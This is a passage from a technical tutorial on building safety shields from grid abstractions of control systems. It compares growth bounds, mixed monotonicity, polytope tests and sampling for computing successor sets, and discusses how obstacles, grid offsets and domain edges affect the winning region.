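The factor of two comes from replacing −1 by 1 in L. The −1 represents the restoring force, which pulls the pendulum back and turns the spreading into a rotation. With 1 in its place, L is the Jacobian of a pendulum balanced upright, where deviations grow. The radius 0.136 is exact for the upright pendulum, but the growth bound gives the same radius for the hanging one because it ignores the sign of this entry.

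The gap between the growth bound and the exact box depends on the sampling period τ. At τ = 0.1, the bound gives a radius of 0.0553 and the exact box has a radius of 0.0547, a negligible difference. At τ = 2π, after a full swing, every state is back where it started, but the bound gives a radius of 26.8.

For a linear system, an easy remedy is to compute the exponential first and take absolute values afterwards. The radius |e^{Aτ}|r is then exactly that of the smallest axis-aligned box containing the successor set, because positive and negative effects have already cancelled inside the exponential. This does not carry over directly to nonlinear systems, because the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, but methods based on mixed monotonicity recover some of the lost sign information.

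### The single-number estimate in Pessoa

Growth bounds refine an older kind of estimate. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* measures the distance between two states as their largest difference in any dimension. It then limits how fast that distance can grow with a Lipschitz-type estimate, which gives the same radius in every dimension.

The example is a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading. An initial distance d grows to at most (1 + 1.267t)d after time t. With a lattice spacing of 0.2 and τ = 0.3, the construction starts from a distance of 0.2, which grows to 0.276, and adds another 0.2 for rounding to the lattice. Every lattice point within 0.476 of the simulated end point becomes a successor, about 108 points on average.

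Reissig and colleagues use the same vehicle. Their L has only two non-zero entries, one for each position coordinate, and both equal

$$|u_1|\sqrt{1 + \tan^2(u_2)/4},$$

where u₁ is the speed and u₂ the steering angle. At full speed and full lock this is 1.267, the constant in the older estimate. In L, however, it multiplies only the heading error, which spreads into the position. The heading error itself does not grow at all. On a grid with nearly the same spacing, the resulting box touches about 10 cells on average for the fastest and most sharply steered input they use.

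Most of the difference between 108 and 10 successors comes from the starting distance rather than the single number. The older construction surrounds each lattice point with a ball whose radius is the full spacing, twice what is needed to cover the space. With a radius of half the spacing, the same estimate would give about 13 successors. Reissig and colleagues report 2.25 seconds for their abstraction, against 13,509 seconds in the older work for a similar problem, but the computers also differed.

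A single error radius works far worse in some other systems. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, tried a method with one radius for all variables on a storm-water pond. The bounds grew so fast that they overflowed the integers used to store them. One suspected reason is that the rain intensity is known to be exactly zero in dry weather, but a common radius gives it the same error as every other variable. Separate bounds for each variable, computed from the exact solutions, stayed usable.

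### Tightening the bound on the same grid

The easiest improvement is to let L depend on the input. For the vehicle, Reissig and colleagues also tried a single L for all inputs, setting each entry to its largest value over the inputs. The number of transitions rose by only 16%, from 37.3 to 43.3 million, but the task of patrolling between two places in a maze without hitting an obstacle no longer had a solution. Even when the vehicle is standing still, the single L adds 0.029 to a position radius of 0.1, while the input-dependent L adds nothing.

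L can also depend on the cell. Rungger notes that SCOTS passes the cell's midpoint to the growth bound for this purpose, and the definition in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) takes the cell as an argument. In the full pendulum equation, ω′ = −sin θ, so the lower-left entry of L has to be at least |cos θ|. The value 1 is valid everywhere but much larger than necessary when the pendulum is near horizontal.

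For a cell of radius 0.05 around θ = π/2 and ω = 0, gravity can lower the angle by at most 0.5 within one time unit, and the initial spread in angle and velocity adds at most 0.1 in either direction. The angle therefore stays between π/2 − 0.6 and π/2 + 0.1, where |cos θ| is at most 0.565. With this bound as the matrix entry, the radius is 0.120 in angle and 0.096 in velocity, instead of 0.136 in both, and the average number of successors falls from 13.8 to 9.9. This method requires a separate enclosure for each cell, or at least for each region of the grid.

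When the bound itself is too crude, Reissig and colleagues suggest covering each cell with smaller boxes, without changing the grid. The tool simulates the midpoint of each small box, applies the growth bound to its smaller radius and takes every cell that any resulting box touches. For the hanging pendulum with τ = 1, the average number of successors then falls as follows.

| Small boxes per cell | Average number of successors |
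|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5.5 |
| Exact image | 4.8 |

With 100 small boxes, the count is lower than the 5.7 for the best single box, because many small boxes fit the slanted edges of the rotated square more closely. Halving the grid spacing instead would leave the average at 13.8, since the radius shrinks in proportion to the cells, and would quadruple the number of cells to store.

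Subdivision adds computing time only while the abstraction is being built. Splitting each side into ten parts takes 100 simulations per cell and input in two dimensions and 1,000 in three. The finished shield is no larger, and the safety game has fewer transitions to process. Further subdivision is worthwhile only while the number of transitions keeps falling noticeably, since smaller boxes do not remove spurious paths.

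### Errors that the radius has to cover

The formula accounts for disturbances through w. If gusts can change the pendulum's angular acceleration by up to 0.01, the integral adds 0.005 to the angle radius and 0.012 to the velocity radius at τ = 1.

Sensor errors need two corrections. If each reading may be off by up to z, the true state may lie up to z outside the cell that the controller looks up, so Rungger and Zamani apply the growth bound to r + z instead of r. The next reading may be off too, so they enlarge the final box by z. For the pendulum, an error of 0.005, a twentieth of the cell width, raises the average number of successors from 13.8 to 16.7.

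Reissig and colleagues show with a four-state example that it is unsound to make only the second correction and treat the sensor error as a little extra noise in the outcome. The controller found this way should always reach its target, but the sensor can report one state as another forever, so that the controller keeps applying the wrong input.

SCOTS does not account for numerical errors. It uses an ordinary Runge–Kutta solver for both the midpoint and the radius, and Rungger warns in the manual that solver inaccuracies and rounding may lead to wrong successor sets. He computed the aircraft abstraction with five solver settings, which took between 233 and 1,036 seconds, and all five gave the same 5.86 billion transitions. This is reassuring but does not prove that the successor sets are correct. To prove it, one can use a validated solver, which returns an interval certain to contain the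 solution, and add the interval's width to the radius.

An invalid bound on the Jacobian is more dangerous because it can make the radius much too small without any visible sign, which makes the shield unsound. One useful check is to simulate many random states from each of a few hundred cells and test whether they all end inside the computed boxes. A single state outside its box proves that something is wrong, but passing the check does not prove that the bound is valid.

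Mahmoud Khaled, who maintains a later version of Rungger and Zamani's tool, advises users to start with a radius of zero to check whether the problem is feasible, and only then to work on the growth bound. With a zero radius, each cell has only one successor, the cell containing the simulated end point. If the game cannot be won with a zero radius, no growth bound will make it winnable on that grid, unless the simulation is inaccurate. Even if the game can be won, the resulting table is not safe to use as a shield, because it ignores nearly every state in each cell.

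All of this assumes that the user has equations to differentiate. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) instead estimates the growth bound from sampled trajectories and calculates how many samples are needed for the bound to be correct with a chosen confidence. For the vehicle, *Scen-Opt* (2026) reports a growth bound that a new sample violates with probability at most 1.03%. A shield built on such a bound may therefore miss real successors.

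## Tighter successor sets: mixed monotonicity, polytopes and sampling

The growth bound gave 12 successors for a pendulum cell that has only six, because it ignores the sign of the restoring force. Mixed monotonicity accounts for such signs. Like the growth bound, it encloses the image of a cell in a box and needs about the same amount of computation, but it computes the box from two opposite corners of the cell instead of a midpoint and a radius.

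### Two evaluations bound a cell

Fix an input and let f be the sampled map, which takes each state to the state one sampling period later. The map is mixed monotone if there is a function g(x, y) of two states that never decreases when x increases, never increases when y increases, and satisfies g(x, x) = f(x). This g is called a decomposition function. For a cell with lowest corner a and highest corner b, every state x in the cell satisfies

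$$g(a,b) \le g(x,b) \le g(x,x) = f(x),$$
$$f(x) = g(x,x) \le g(b,x) \le g(b,a),$$

where the inequalities apply to each dimension separately. The image of the cell therefore lies in the box from g(a, b) to g(b, a), and two evaluations are enough in any number of dimensions.

Mathematicians had used such functions to study the stability of dynamical systems. In 2015, Coogan and Arcak's *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems* used them in an algorithm for building abstractions and tested it on a model of an insect population and on the signals of a traffic network. An earlier method used two corners in this way for monotone systems, where a higher starting state always leads to a higher end state. For these systems, g(x, y) = f(x), and the box runs from the image of the lowest corner to the image of the highest. The cart is monotone, since starting further along or faster never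 leaves it further back or slower.

A decomposition function is easy to write down if every partial derivative of f keeps one sign. In the formula for f_i, use x_j wherever f_i increases with the j-th variable and y_j wherever it decreases. Coogan and Arcak treat bounded disturbances in the same way, as extra variables. One of their examples has the first component

$$f_1 = 5x_1 - x_2^3 + 5d_1^2,$$

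with x₁ in [0.6, 1], x₂ in [0.3, 1] and a disturbance d₁ in [0, 0.3]. The lower bound takes the smallest x₁ and d₁ but the largest x₂, which gives 2. The upper bound reverses all three choices and gives 5.423. A real state attains each bound, so no smaller box would do.

### Derivatives that change sign

Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, extended the construction to derivatives that change sign but stay bounded. If a derivative ranges from −p to q, with p no larger than q, they use x_j in the formula and add p(x_j − y_j). The added term makes g increase in x_j everywhere and vanishes when x = y. If p is larger than q, they use y_j and add q(x_j − y_j) instead.

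Every continuously differentiable map on a bounded, closed region therefore has a decomposition function, so mixed monotonicity alone is little guide to how tight the resulting box will be. For example, f(x) = x² has a derivative between −0.4 and 0.4 on the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and the construction gives g(x, y) = x² + 0.4(x − y).

| Method | Interval for x² |
|---|---|
| True image | [0, 0.04] |
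| Midpoint, plus or minus the largest derivative times the radius | [−0.08, 0.08] |
| Decomposition function from derivative bounds | [−0.12, 0.20] |
| The same, after splitting the interval at 0 | [0, 0.04] |

The decomposition function does worse here than the cruder midpoint estimate. Splitting removes all the error because the derivative keeps one sign on each half. Yang and colleagues recommend such splitting in general, though it requires bounding the derivatives again on each piece.

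Better formulas may also exist. *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) decomposes a squared term by using the product xy when x is negative and y positive, which gives [−0.04, 0.04] in this example. *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions* (Tahir, 2023) proves that every polynomial has a polynomial decomposition function, sometimes a much tighter one than derivative bounds give. It also shows how to build g from parts, by swapping the two arguments in any term with a negative coefficient and using g₁(g₂(x, y), g₂(y, x)) for a map made of two successive steps.

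### The tightest decomposition function, and its cost

The definition of tightness comes from Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*. They call a decomposition function tight if no other one gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound for any box. For a differential equation x′ = h(x), they show that the tight function is

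$$\delta_i(x,y) = \begin{cases} \min\{h_i(z) : x \le z \le y,\ z_i = x_i\} & \text{if } x \le y,\\ \max\{h_i(z) : y \le z \le x,\ z_i = x_i\} & \text{if } y \le x. \end{cases}$$

The condition z_i = x_i is there because only states at the lower edge of the box in dimension i can move that edge down. For a sampled map, one drops the condition and minimizes f_i over the whole cell.

For a sampled map this is circular, because evaluating the tight function means finding the smallest box around the image, which was the original problem. For a differential equation it means solving optimization problems at every step of the numerical integration. A three-dimensional system with a million cells, ten inputs and 100 evaluations per simulation would require six billion optimizations. A formula can sometimes replace the optimization. For the squared term above, the minimum is zero if the interval contains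 zero, and one of the two endpoint values otherwise. But Abate and colleagues warn that the number of cases in such formulas can grow exponentially with the number of states and disturbances. In the tutorial *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, Coogan therefore considers the general construction of limited practical use and expects most decomposition functions to come from knowledge of the particular system.

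### The pendulum, twice

For the linearized pendulum with τ = 1, the sampled map is a rotation by 1 radian:

$$\theta_1 = 0.540\,\theta + 0.841\,\omega, \qquad \omega_1 = -0.841\,\theta + 0.540\,\omega.$$

All four coefficients have fixed signs, so the decomposition function takes θ in the second equation from y and everything else from x. For the cell with θ and ω both in [0.1, 0.2), the two evaluations give a box from 0.138 to 0.276 in θ and from −0.114 to 0.024 in ω. This is the smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated cell. The pendulum can reach all six cells that the box touches.

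Most systems come as differential equations that nobody can solve in closed form. The usual approach is then to find a decomposition function g for the right-hand side and simulate two copies of the system together, one for each corner of the box:

$$x' = g(x,y), \qquad y' = g(y,x).$$

Yang and colleagues prove that the end point of this larger system is itself a decomposition function for the sampled map, so the box is sound. For the pendulum, θ′ = ω and ω′ = −θ, and the equations for the lower and upper edges are

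$$\theta_{\text{lo}}' = \omega_{\text{lo}}, \quad \omega_{\text{lo}}' = -\theta_{\text{hi}}, \quad \theta_{\text{hi}}' = \omega_{\text{hi}}, \quad \omega_{\text{hi}}' = -\theta_{\text{lo}}.$$

Subtracting the lower edges from the upper ones shows that the widths in θ and ω each grow at a rate equal to the other. If the widths start equal, both grow as exp(τ). The midpoint follows the true motion, so the resulting box is exactly the one the growth bound gives, with the same 12 successors.

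The same happens for every linear system. Coogan splits the matrix into A = A₁ − A₂, where A₂ holds the absolute values of the negative off-diagonal entries, and uses g(x, y) = A₁x − A₂y. The widths then grow according to A₁ + A₂, which is the matrix L of the growth bound. A different g would not help the pendulum, because this one is already tight.

The loss occurs because the two-copy system stores only a box at every moment. Rotating the cell by 1 radian and then enclosing it in a box gives a radius of 0.069. Enclosing it in a new box after every half radian gives 0.092, and doing so after every tenth of a radian gives 0.124. The two-copy system does this continuously, which gives 0.136. Abate and colleagues therefore claim only that their tight function gives the best box this method can produce.

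### Where mixed monotonicity wins

The two-copy method gives much tighter successor sets for nonlinear systems whose derivatives keep their signs, because it uses the actual rates of change at the edges of the box, while the growth bound has to use the largest derivative anywhere along the way. For x′ = x² with the starting cell [0.4, 0.6), τ = 1 and cells of width 0.2, a valid growth bound gave a radius of 2.0 and so lists 22 successors. Trajectories of a one-dimensional equation cannot cross, so the system is monotone and the two end points determine the reachable interval. Since 0.4 moves to 0.667 and 0.6 moves to 1.5, the cell has five successors, none of them spurious.

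The two-copy box is never wider than the growth bound's if the signs are fixed and L is valid throughout the boxes the two copies pass through. It can be wider if the signs change, as the x² table shows. Yang and colleagues mention thermal systems and traffic networks as naturally monotone or mixed monotone, so these are the obvious candidates for the two-copy method.

*Abstraction of Continuous-time Systems Based on Feedback Controllers and Mixed Monotonicity* gets a stronger result by also changing the controller. It solves a small control problem for moving between regions, and reports fewer transitions for the same number of states. A shield benefits only if the agent chooses among these feedback controllers rather than supplying its own constant input.

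Mixed monotonicity can also certify that a transition is real. Abate and colleagues use the dynamics in reversed time to compute a box that lies inside the reachable set. For the pendulum, the radius of this box shrinks as exp(−τ), to 0.018. When the box is placed around the end point of the cell above, it touches two cells, so at least two of the 12 transitions are genuine. Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani (2020), in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems*, store both an outer and an inner set of transitions. In their experiments, the gap between the two resulting winning regions narrowed on finer grids.

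### Polytopes tested against candidate cells

Even the smallest box around a rotated cell has corners that the cell does not reach. For example, the image of the pendulum cell with θ in [0, 0.1) and ω in [0.1, 0.2) fits in a box from 0.084 to 0.222 in θ and from −0.030 to 0.108 in ω, which touches nine cells. The image is a tilted square that touches only five of them, arranged in a cross. The other four are spurious successors that any method based on a single box will list.

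A polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points, can follow the tilted edges. Peper and colleagues first use the bounding box to find candidate cells, then test each one against the polytope. The box test is fast and rejects most of the grid, so the slower polytope test runs on only a few cells. In the plane, the polytope test checks whether a line separates the cell from the polytope.

The polytope has 2ⁿ generating points in n dimensions, one for each corner of the cell. For an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), the convex hull of the corner images is exactly the image of the cell. For a nonlinear map, the hull may miss part of the image. For example, x² maps both ends of the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 to 0.04, so the hull is a single point, while the true image is the interval from 0 to 0.04. The corner images alone therefore do not guarantee a conservative result for nonlinear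 systems, although Peper and colleagues present the polytope method as conservative for them too.

A sound version replaces the map with its linear approximation at the midpoint, takes the hull of the corners' images under that approximation, and enlarges the hull by a bound on the approximation error. For x² this gives [−0.04, 0.04]. Taylor models and zonotopes are other set representations that account for the error similarly.

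In Peper and colleagues' experiments with a unicycle on 60³ cells, using polytopes instead of boxes reduced the average number of successors from 9.62 to 8.72 but increased the time to build the abstraction from 9 to 162 seconds. The share of truly safe cells that they could verify rose only from 21.7% to 22.0%. Polytopes helped more with a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, where the largest successor set shrank from 80 cells to 51 and the verified share rose from 83.6% to 89.1%. Some of the removed successors may have been real if the polytopes were only hulls of corner images.

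The other obstacle is that the number of corners grows exponentially with dimension. A six-dimensional cell has 64 corners and a ten-dimensional cell has 1,024, whereas mixed monotonicity needs two evaluations in either case. Coogan and Arcak gave this growth as a reason for their method.

### Sampled successors

All these methods need equations with known derivatives, whereas the sampling that Brorholt and colleagues use needs only a simulator. They start runs from a grid of points in each cell, with n evenly spaced points per dimension (n² in two dimensions, n³ in three), and record where the runs end. If the outcome is random, they either sample the random variables as extra dimensions or use the worst value, such as the strongest damping for a bouncing ball.

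This is in effect the subdivision method from the growth bound with each small box shrunk to a point, so it does not account for the states between the points.

Sampling four points can miss successors of the pendulum cell that has five. The cell's four corners end in the four outer cells of the cross and miss the middle one, where 81% of the states go. Four points a quarter of the way in from each side all end in the middle cell and miss the other four. A 3 × 3 grid that includes the corners and the centre finds all five.

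Brorholt and colleagues tested the computed transitions on the bouncing ball. They drew 10⁸ random states, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the transitions included the resulting move. With three sample points per dimension, the transitions included it more than 99% of the time on every grid with a spacing of 1 or less. Adding sample points improved accuracy more than refining the grid did.

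Even at 99% accuracy per step, a two-minute episode of the bouncing ball, which has 1,200 decisions, could include up to 12 moves that the shield's model lacks. Most would be harmless, since a missed successor matters only if including it would have made the shield block the input. Brorholt and colleagues offer this robustness as one explanation for their shields' good test results. But it is an observation about particular models, and when successors are missing, the proof that an allowed input always leads back into the winning region no longer applies.

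They test the finished shield instead, by running a random agent under it for a million episodes. If no accidents occur, the test gives statistical evidence that the shield is safe for that agent, those starting states and that distribution of outcomes. This evidence does not necessarily apply to a trained agent, which may spend much of its time near a boundary where the reward is high and the random agent rarely goes.

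### What the missing-mass certificate certifies

Peper and colleagues try to recover a guarantee by counting. They draw N states uniformly from the whole state space and record each transition from cell to cell. The missing mass M is the total probability of the transitions that have not yet appeared, in other words the chance that the next draw will reveal a new one. If c₁ is the number of transitions seen exactly once, then with probability at least 1 − α,

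$$M \le \frac{c_1}{N} + (2\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{N}}.$$

The first term is a classical estimate of the missing mass based on how many transitions were seen only once, since many such transitions suggest that many others remain unseen. The second term accounts for the error in that estimate. In the paper's worked example, 10,000 samples with 12 transitions seen once bound the missing mass by 0.0935 with 95% confidence. If the bound is below a chosen threshold β, the sample must contain every transition with probability at least β.

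The certificate is weak because its threshold refers to the whole state space. For the unicycle, Peper and colleagues chose β = 0.01 and a confidence of 99%, which took 19.3 million samples. The grid has 216,000 cells, so a uniform draw has a probability of about 0.000005 of landing in any given cell. No single transition has a probability near 0.01, so the guarantee of having found every transition at least that likely is vacuous. The certificate still bounds the total probability of the missed transitions, but a total just under 0.01 could include every transition out of 2,159 cells.

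The number of samples needed soon becomes impractical as the threshold falls. To guarantee capturing every transition made by at least a hundredth of a cell, β would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The second term then requires more than 5 × 10¹⁶ samples, even if no transition is seen only once. The certificate also applies to a system whose controller is already fixed, whereas a shield needs the transitions for every input.

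Sampling each cell separately is more informative. If a fraction q of a cell's states leads to some successor, N random samples from the cell miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. In the pendulum's cross, the topmost cell receives 0.7% of the states, so a hundred samples miss it 49% of the time and a thousand miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But no finite number of samples rules out a successor that only a tiny part of the cell reaches, and that successor could be the unsafe one.

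Samples can give guaranteed bounds if the system's structure constrains what happens between them. In a monotone system, the successor of a simulated state is an upper bound on the successors of all states below it. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* uses data from monotone systems to build a pair of abstractions without an explicit model.

In the worked example in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026), replacing the model with data shrank the safe region computed from one abstraction and enlarged the region computed from the other. The paper leaves mixed-monotone systems for future work.

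### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the builder knows about the system. If the sampled map has a formula, as it does for any linear system, two evaluations of its decomposition function give the smallest possible box wherever the derivatives don't change sign. In two or three dimensions, a polytope test is worth adding if the images are strongly tilted.

If only a differential equation is available, the choice of method depends on the signs of its Jacobian entries. Two corner simulations are best for a monotone system, and the two-copy system is a good choice for a nonlinear one whose signs are fixed. For a linear equation, or one whose derivatives change sign within many cells, the growth bound is simpler and often no worse. Either method gives tighter successor sets if the builder splits cells into smaller boxes while computing successors, and the builder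 should try this before refining the grid.

Sampling is for models that none of these methods can handle, and a shield built on it should come with a statistical claim rather than a proof. It is also a quick first test for every other model, because if the game is lost with sampled successors, it is lost with every sound method on the same grid.

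## Marking unsafe cells and the edges of the domain

On the coarse cart grid, all 40 cells were safe before the deletion procedure began because the walls stand exactly on grid lines. Obstacles rarely line up with the grid this way. A cell is safe only if every point in it is safe, so an obstacle rules out every cell it overlaps, and the deletion procedure then removes more cells around those. The edge of the grid can cause cells to be removed in the same way, even where the real system has no limit.

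### Rounding the safe set inwards

A builder has to round the safe set inwards and the obstacles outwards. Rungger and Zamani provide an option for each direction in SCOTS. INNER selects the cells that lie wholly inside a given set, and OUTER selects all cells that intersect it. The set of starting states also needs OUTER, since every cell that contains a starting state has to be in the winning region.

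Take a polytope, the set of states x with Hx ≤ b, and a cell with midpoint p and radius r. To allow for sensor errors of up to z, both options enlarge the cell's radius to r + z, as SCOTS also does before applying the growth bound. The enlarged cell lies inside the polytope if every row i of H satisfies

$$\sum_j H_{ij}\,p_j + \sum_j |H_{ij}|\,(r_j + z_j) \le b_i.$$

Changing the plus sign between the two sums to a minus gives a quick test for OUTER. The test selects every cell that intersects the polytope, but near a sharp corner it may also select a few that do not.

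For an ellipsoid, the set of states with |E(x − q)| ≤ 1, SCOTS tests only the cell's midpoint p. OUTER selects the cell if |E(p − q)| ≤ 1 + s and INNER if |E(p − q)| ≤ 1 − s, where s is the largest value of |Ex| on a box of radius r + z around the origin. For a disc, OUTER adds half the cell's diagonal to the radius in every direction. This is the right amount for a cell that meets the disc at a corner but too much for a square cell directly beside the disc, which OUTER selects even if its nearest edge is 0.2 cell widths away.

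Other constraints need their own tests. In Rungger's aircraft example, the landing target requires a vertical speed v sin γ of at least −0.91 m/s, where v is the speed and γ the flight path angle. The example code takes the value at the cell's midpoint and subtracts an allowance for the rest of the cell. When it computes the angle's part of the allowance, it subtracts the sensor error from half the cell width instead of adding it. The test is still sound with these numbers because the code overestimates the effect of speed by a larger amount. At 75 m/s, the allowance is 0.074 m/s, when 0.036 m/s would be enough. With a larger angle error, the same code could accept a cell that is partly outside the target.

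Many requirements are written in temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "until". Peper and colleagues give each condition p in a formula two labels. A cell *must* satisfy p if all of its states do, and it *may* satisfy p if at least one does. To translate a formula, they move every negation inwards until it applies to a single condition, then replace p with "must p" and "not p" with "not may p". The temporal operators stay the same. Mixing up the labels is unsound. For example, if "not in the obstacle" uses the must label, it excludes only cells wholly inside the obstacle and accepts cells that are partly inside it.

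The translation can also lose cells that are entirely safe. Suppose the safe set is two rooms that meet at x = 5 m. A cell from 4.8 to 5.2 m lies wholly in neither room, so it fails the condition "must be in room A or must be in room B", and a barrier of cells marked unsafe appears between the rooms. Adding the rooms one at a time with INNER has the same effect. Starting from the whole grid and removing the obstacles avoids this, since it removes only cells that meet an obstacle.

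Uppaal Coshy labels cells using the same sample points that it uses to find successors. Brorholt and colleagues accept a cell if all of its points, which include the corners, are safe. This is reliable for a convex safe set, because a box whose corners lie in a convex set lies entirely within it. But an obstacle can fit between the points. If a cell 1 m wide has three points per dimension, a round post with a radius of 35 cm can stand between them without touching any of them. Their bouncing ball avoids this problem because it fails by entering a separate "stopped" mode, and each cell belongs to a single mode.

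### What a cut boundary costs

Peper and colleagues' unicycle must stay more than 5 units from a point in a field of 50 by 40 units. The forbidden disc has an area of 78.5 square units. On the three grids they use for this system, the disc makes the following cells unsafe at every heading.

| Cells per dimension | Cell size | Unsafe cells | Their area | Excess over the disc | Average area over all grid offsets |
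|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 4 | 7 | 140 | 78% | 189 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 2 | 22 | 110 | 40% | 129 |
| 60 | 0.83 × 0.67 | 162 | 90 | 15% | 94 |

The last column shows what to expect if the grid's position has nothing to do with the obstacle's. A cell of size a by b meets a disc of radius R exactly when its midpoint lies in the disc widened by half a cell in each dimension. Averaged over all offsets, the unsafe cells therefore have an area of

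$$\pi R^2 + 2R(a+b) + ab.$$

For small cells the last term is negligible, so the excess is proportional to the cell width. The same holds for any smooth boundary, because the cells it cuts form a layer 1 to 1.4 cells thick, depending on the slope, and about half of this layer is safe space. Halving the cell width halves the loss but requires eight times as many cells in three dimensions.

A narrow gap either stays passable or closes completely, depending on where the cell edges fall. For example, a corridor between walls at 3.0 m and 4.1 m, on a grid with cells 1 m wide, has one free column of cells if there are edges at 3.05 and 4.05 m. If the edges are at 3.2 and 4.2 m, each wall cuts into one of the two columns that cover the corridor, and no free cell remains. The agent then can't pass, even if the rooms at both ends are in the winning region.

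Only 10% of grid offsets leave this 1.1 m corridor open. For a corridor of width W and cells of width h, the share is (W − h)/h when W is between h and 2h. A corridor must be at least two cells wide to have a free column at every offset, and one exactly two cells wide can still be closed if its walls touch cell edges. A sensor error of 5 cm closes the 1.1 m corridor at every offset because it widens the cell by 5 cm on each side.

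A free column may still be too narrow to drive through. A heading cell contains headings slightly to the left and right of the corridor's direction, so a vehicle that drives forward near the side of the column may enter a wall cell. The shield would then let the vehicle stand in the corridor but not move along it. The free space has to be wide enough for some input to correct the drift.

### Moving the grid

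Brorholt and colleagues let the user set a grid offset for each dimension. SCOTS has no such setting. It centres its cells on multiples of the grid spacing, so 1 m cells have edges at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 m, and the corridor is closed. Moving the coordinate origin by 0.55 m puts the edges at 3.05 and 4.05 m, which opens the corridor without adding any cells to it.

For a single straight wall parallel to the grid, a good offset saves half a cell's width on average and almost a whole cell at best. Two parallel walls can both lie next to grid lines only if the distance between them is close to a multiple of the spacing, so the builder should choose the spacing and the offset together. For example, cells just under 0.55 m wide give the corridor two free columns. The unicycle's disc happens to be well placed on all three grids. Its edges in both dimensions fall on grid lines, except for one edge in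 the second dimension on the coarsest grid. Even on that grid, this placement reduces the unsafe area from an average of 189 to 140.

Exact alignment can also make a cell unsafe solely because of points on its edge. Two of the 162 unsafe cells on the finest grid contain only a single point of the obstacle, where the disc touches a grid line. They would be safe if the requirement were "at least 5" instead of "more than 5". The field's boundary makes more cells unsafe, because Peper and colleagues require both coordinates to be strictly greater than zero. With half-open cells, the first row and the first column contain states at exactly zero. For this reason alone, 19 of the 100 position cells on the coarsest grid are unsafe, as are 119 of the 3,600 on the finest.

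In SCOTS, which uses closed cells, the result depends on how the user describes the wall. INNER keeps a cell that ends exactly at the edge of the safe set, but OUTER removes the same cell if the user describes the wall as an obstacle. Rounding errors can change the result of either test. Leaving a small gap between the grid line and the wall, as in the corridor with edges at 3.05 and 4.05 m, makes the result predictable.

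No offset can align a rectangular grid with a slanted wall. A corridor at 45° must be at least 1.41 cell widths wide to contain a single square cell, and at least 2.12 to contain an unbroken staircase of cells that share edges. One remedy is to use coordinates in which the wall is straight. Another is to place cell boundaries along the constraints. TuLiP, a toolbox for synthesizing controllers, starts from a partition in which each condition holds either throughout a cell or nowhere in it, then refines the partition according to which cells can reach which. But Rungger and Zamani point out that TuLiP accepts only piecewise affine dynamics, which excludes systems such as the unicycle.

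### Where the grid ends

The grid covers a bounded region even when the state space is unbounded, and the cells beyond its edge are called overflow cells. In the maze example of Reissig and colleagues, one overflow cell contains all states with a first coordinate of at least 10.1. SCOTS computes no transitions from overflow cells. It also makes an input unavailable if any successor is an overflow cell, so no input available in the safety game can take the system off the grid.

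The same mechanism can handle obstacles. Rungger and Zamani move every cell that an obstacle touches into the overflow, which gives the same winning region as marking those cells unsafe and leaves fewer transitions to compute.

The edge of the grid is a poor substitute for a real wall, however. In SCOTS, the user's limits apply to cell midpoints, so with limits of 0 and 10 and a spacing of 0.2, the grid covers −0.1 to 10.1. If a real wall stands at 0 and the user gives no separate safe set, the shield may let the system go 0.1 units into the wall.

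The opposite mistake is to let the grid end where the real system has no limit. Suppose the cart's track continues well beyond 10 m, but the builder grids only the first 10 m. The shield then treats the 10 m mark as a wall. On the coarse grid, this needlessly loses the four cells that the deletion procedure removed near the right-hand wall. A finer grid recovers only part of this loss, because a cart at almost 2 m/s still needs 2 m to stop before the edge. The loss at an artificial edge does not vanish as the cells shrink, unlike the layer of cut cells along an obstacle.

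Enlarging the domain shows whether an artificial edge has reduced the winning region. The builder keeps the cells, inputs, sampling period and labels fixed, adds whole cells beyond the edge, and solves the game again. The old winning region cannot shrink, because each of its cells still has an input whose successors all lie within the region. Any cells in the old domain that become winning were losing only because of the edge. For the cart, adding 3 m of track recovers all four such cells.

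The extension should be at least as long as the distance the system can cover in one period, since a shorter one may change nothing even if the edge matters. Comparing the allowed inputs is also useful, because they can change even when the winning cells do not. On the original cart with two real walls, widening the velocity range from [−2, 2) to [−3, 3) adds no winning cells within the old range, but the shield now allows a cart moving right at 1 to 2 m/s to accelerate in the first metre of the track. Previously, it did not allow this anywhere on the track.

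The bouncing ball has edges of this kind in both dimensions. Brorholt and colleagues grid heights from 0 to 11 m and velocities from −13 to 13 m/s, but a ball dropped from 11 m lands at 14.7 m/s. It is outside the velocity range for the last 0.17 seconds of its fall, and the player, who decides every 0.1 seconds, makes at least one decision in that time.

Uppaal Coshy maps every state outside the grid's bounds to a single outside cell and offers four ways to treat it. By default, the tool stops with an error. The user can instead declare the cell unsafe, declare it safe, or have the tool classify it by sampling states beyond the bounds. For the ball, the samples include states such as a stopped ball at a height of 22 m with a velocity of 26 m/s. This state may never occur, but it is formally unsafe, so the tool treats the whole outside cell as unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting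 the ball when it is already moving fast.

Declaring the outside safe gives a more permissive shield, and Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run in 10,000 with an agent trained under it. This choice is harder to justify with a proof, because the outside cell leads only back to itself. In the model, a ball that leaves the grid therefore stays safe forever, but a real ball returns. A proof would have to address this, for instance by showing that the ball always comes back in a winning cell. Without such an argument, a larger grid is safer. In his notes for a later version of Rungger and Zamani's tool, Khaled recommends simulating the system before fixing the bounds, to see how much room it needs.

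### Angles that wrap around

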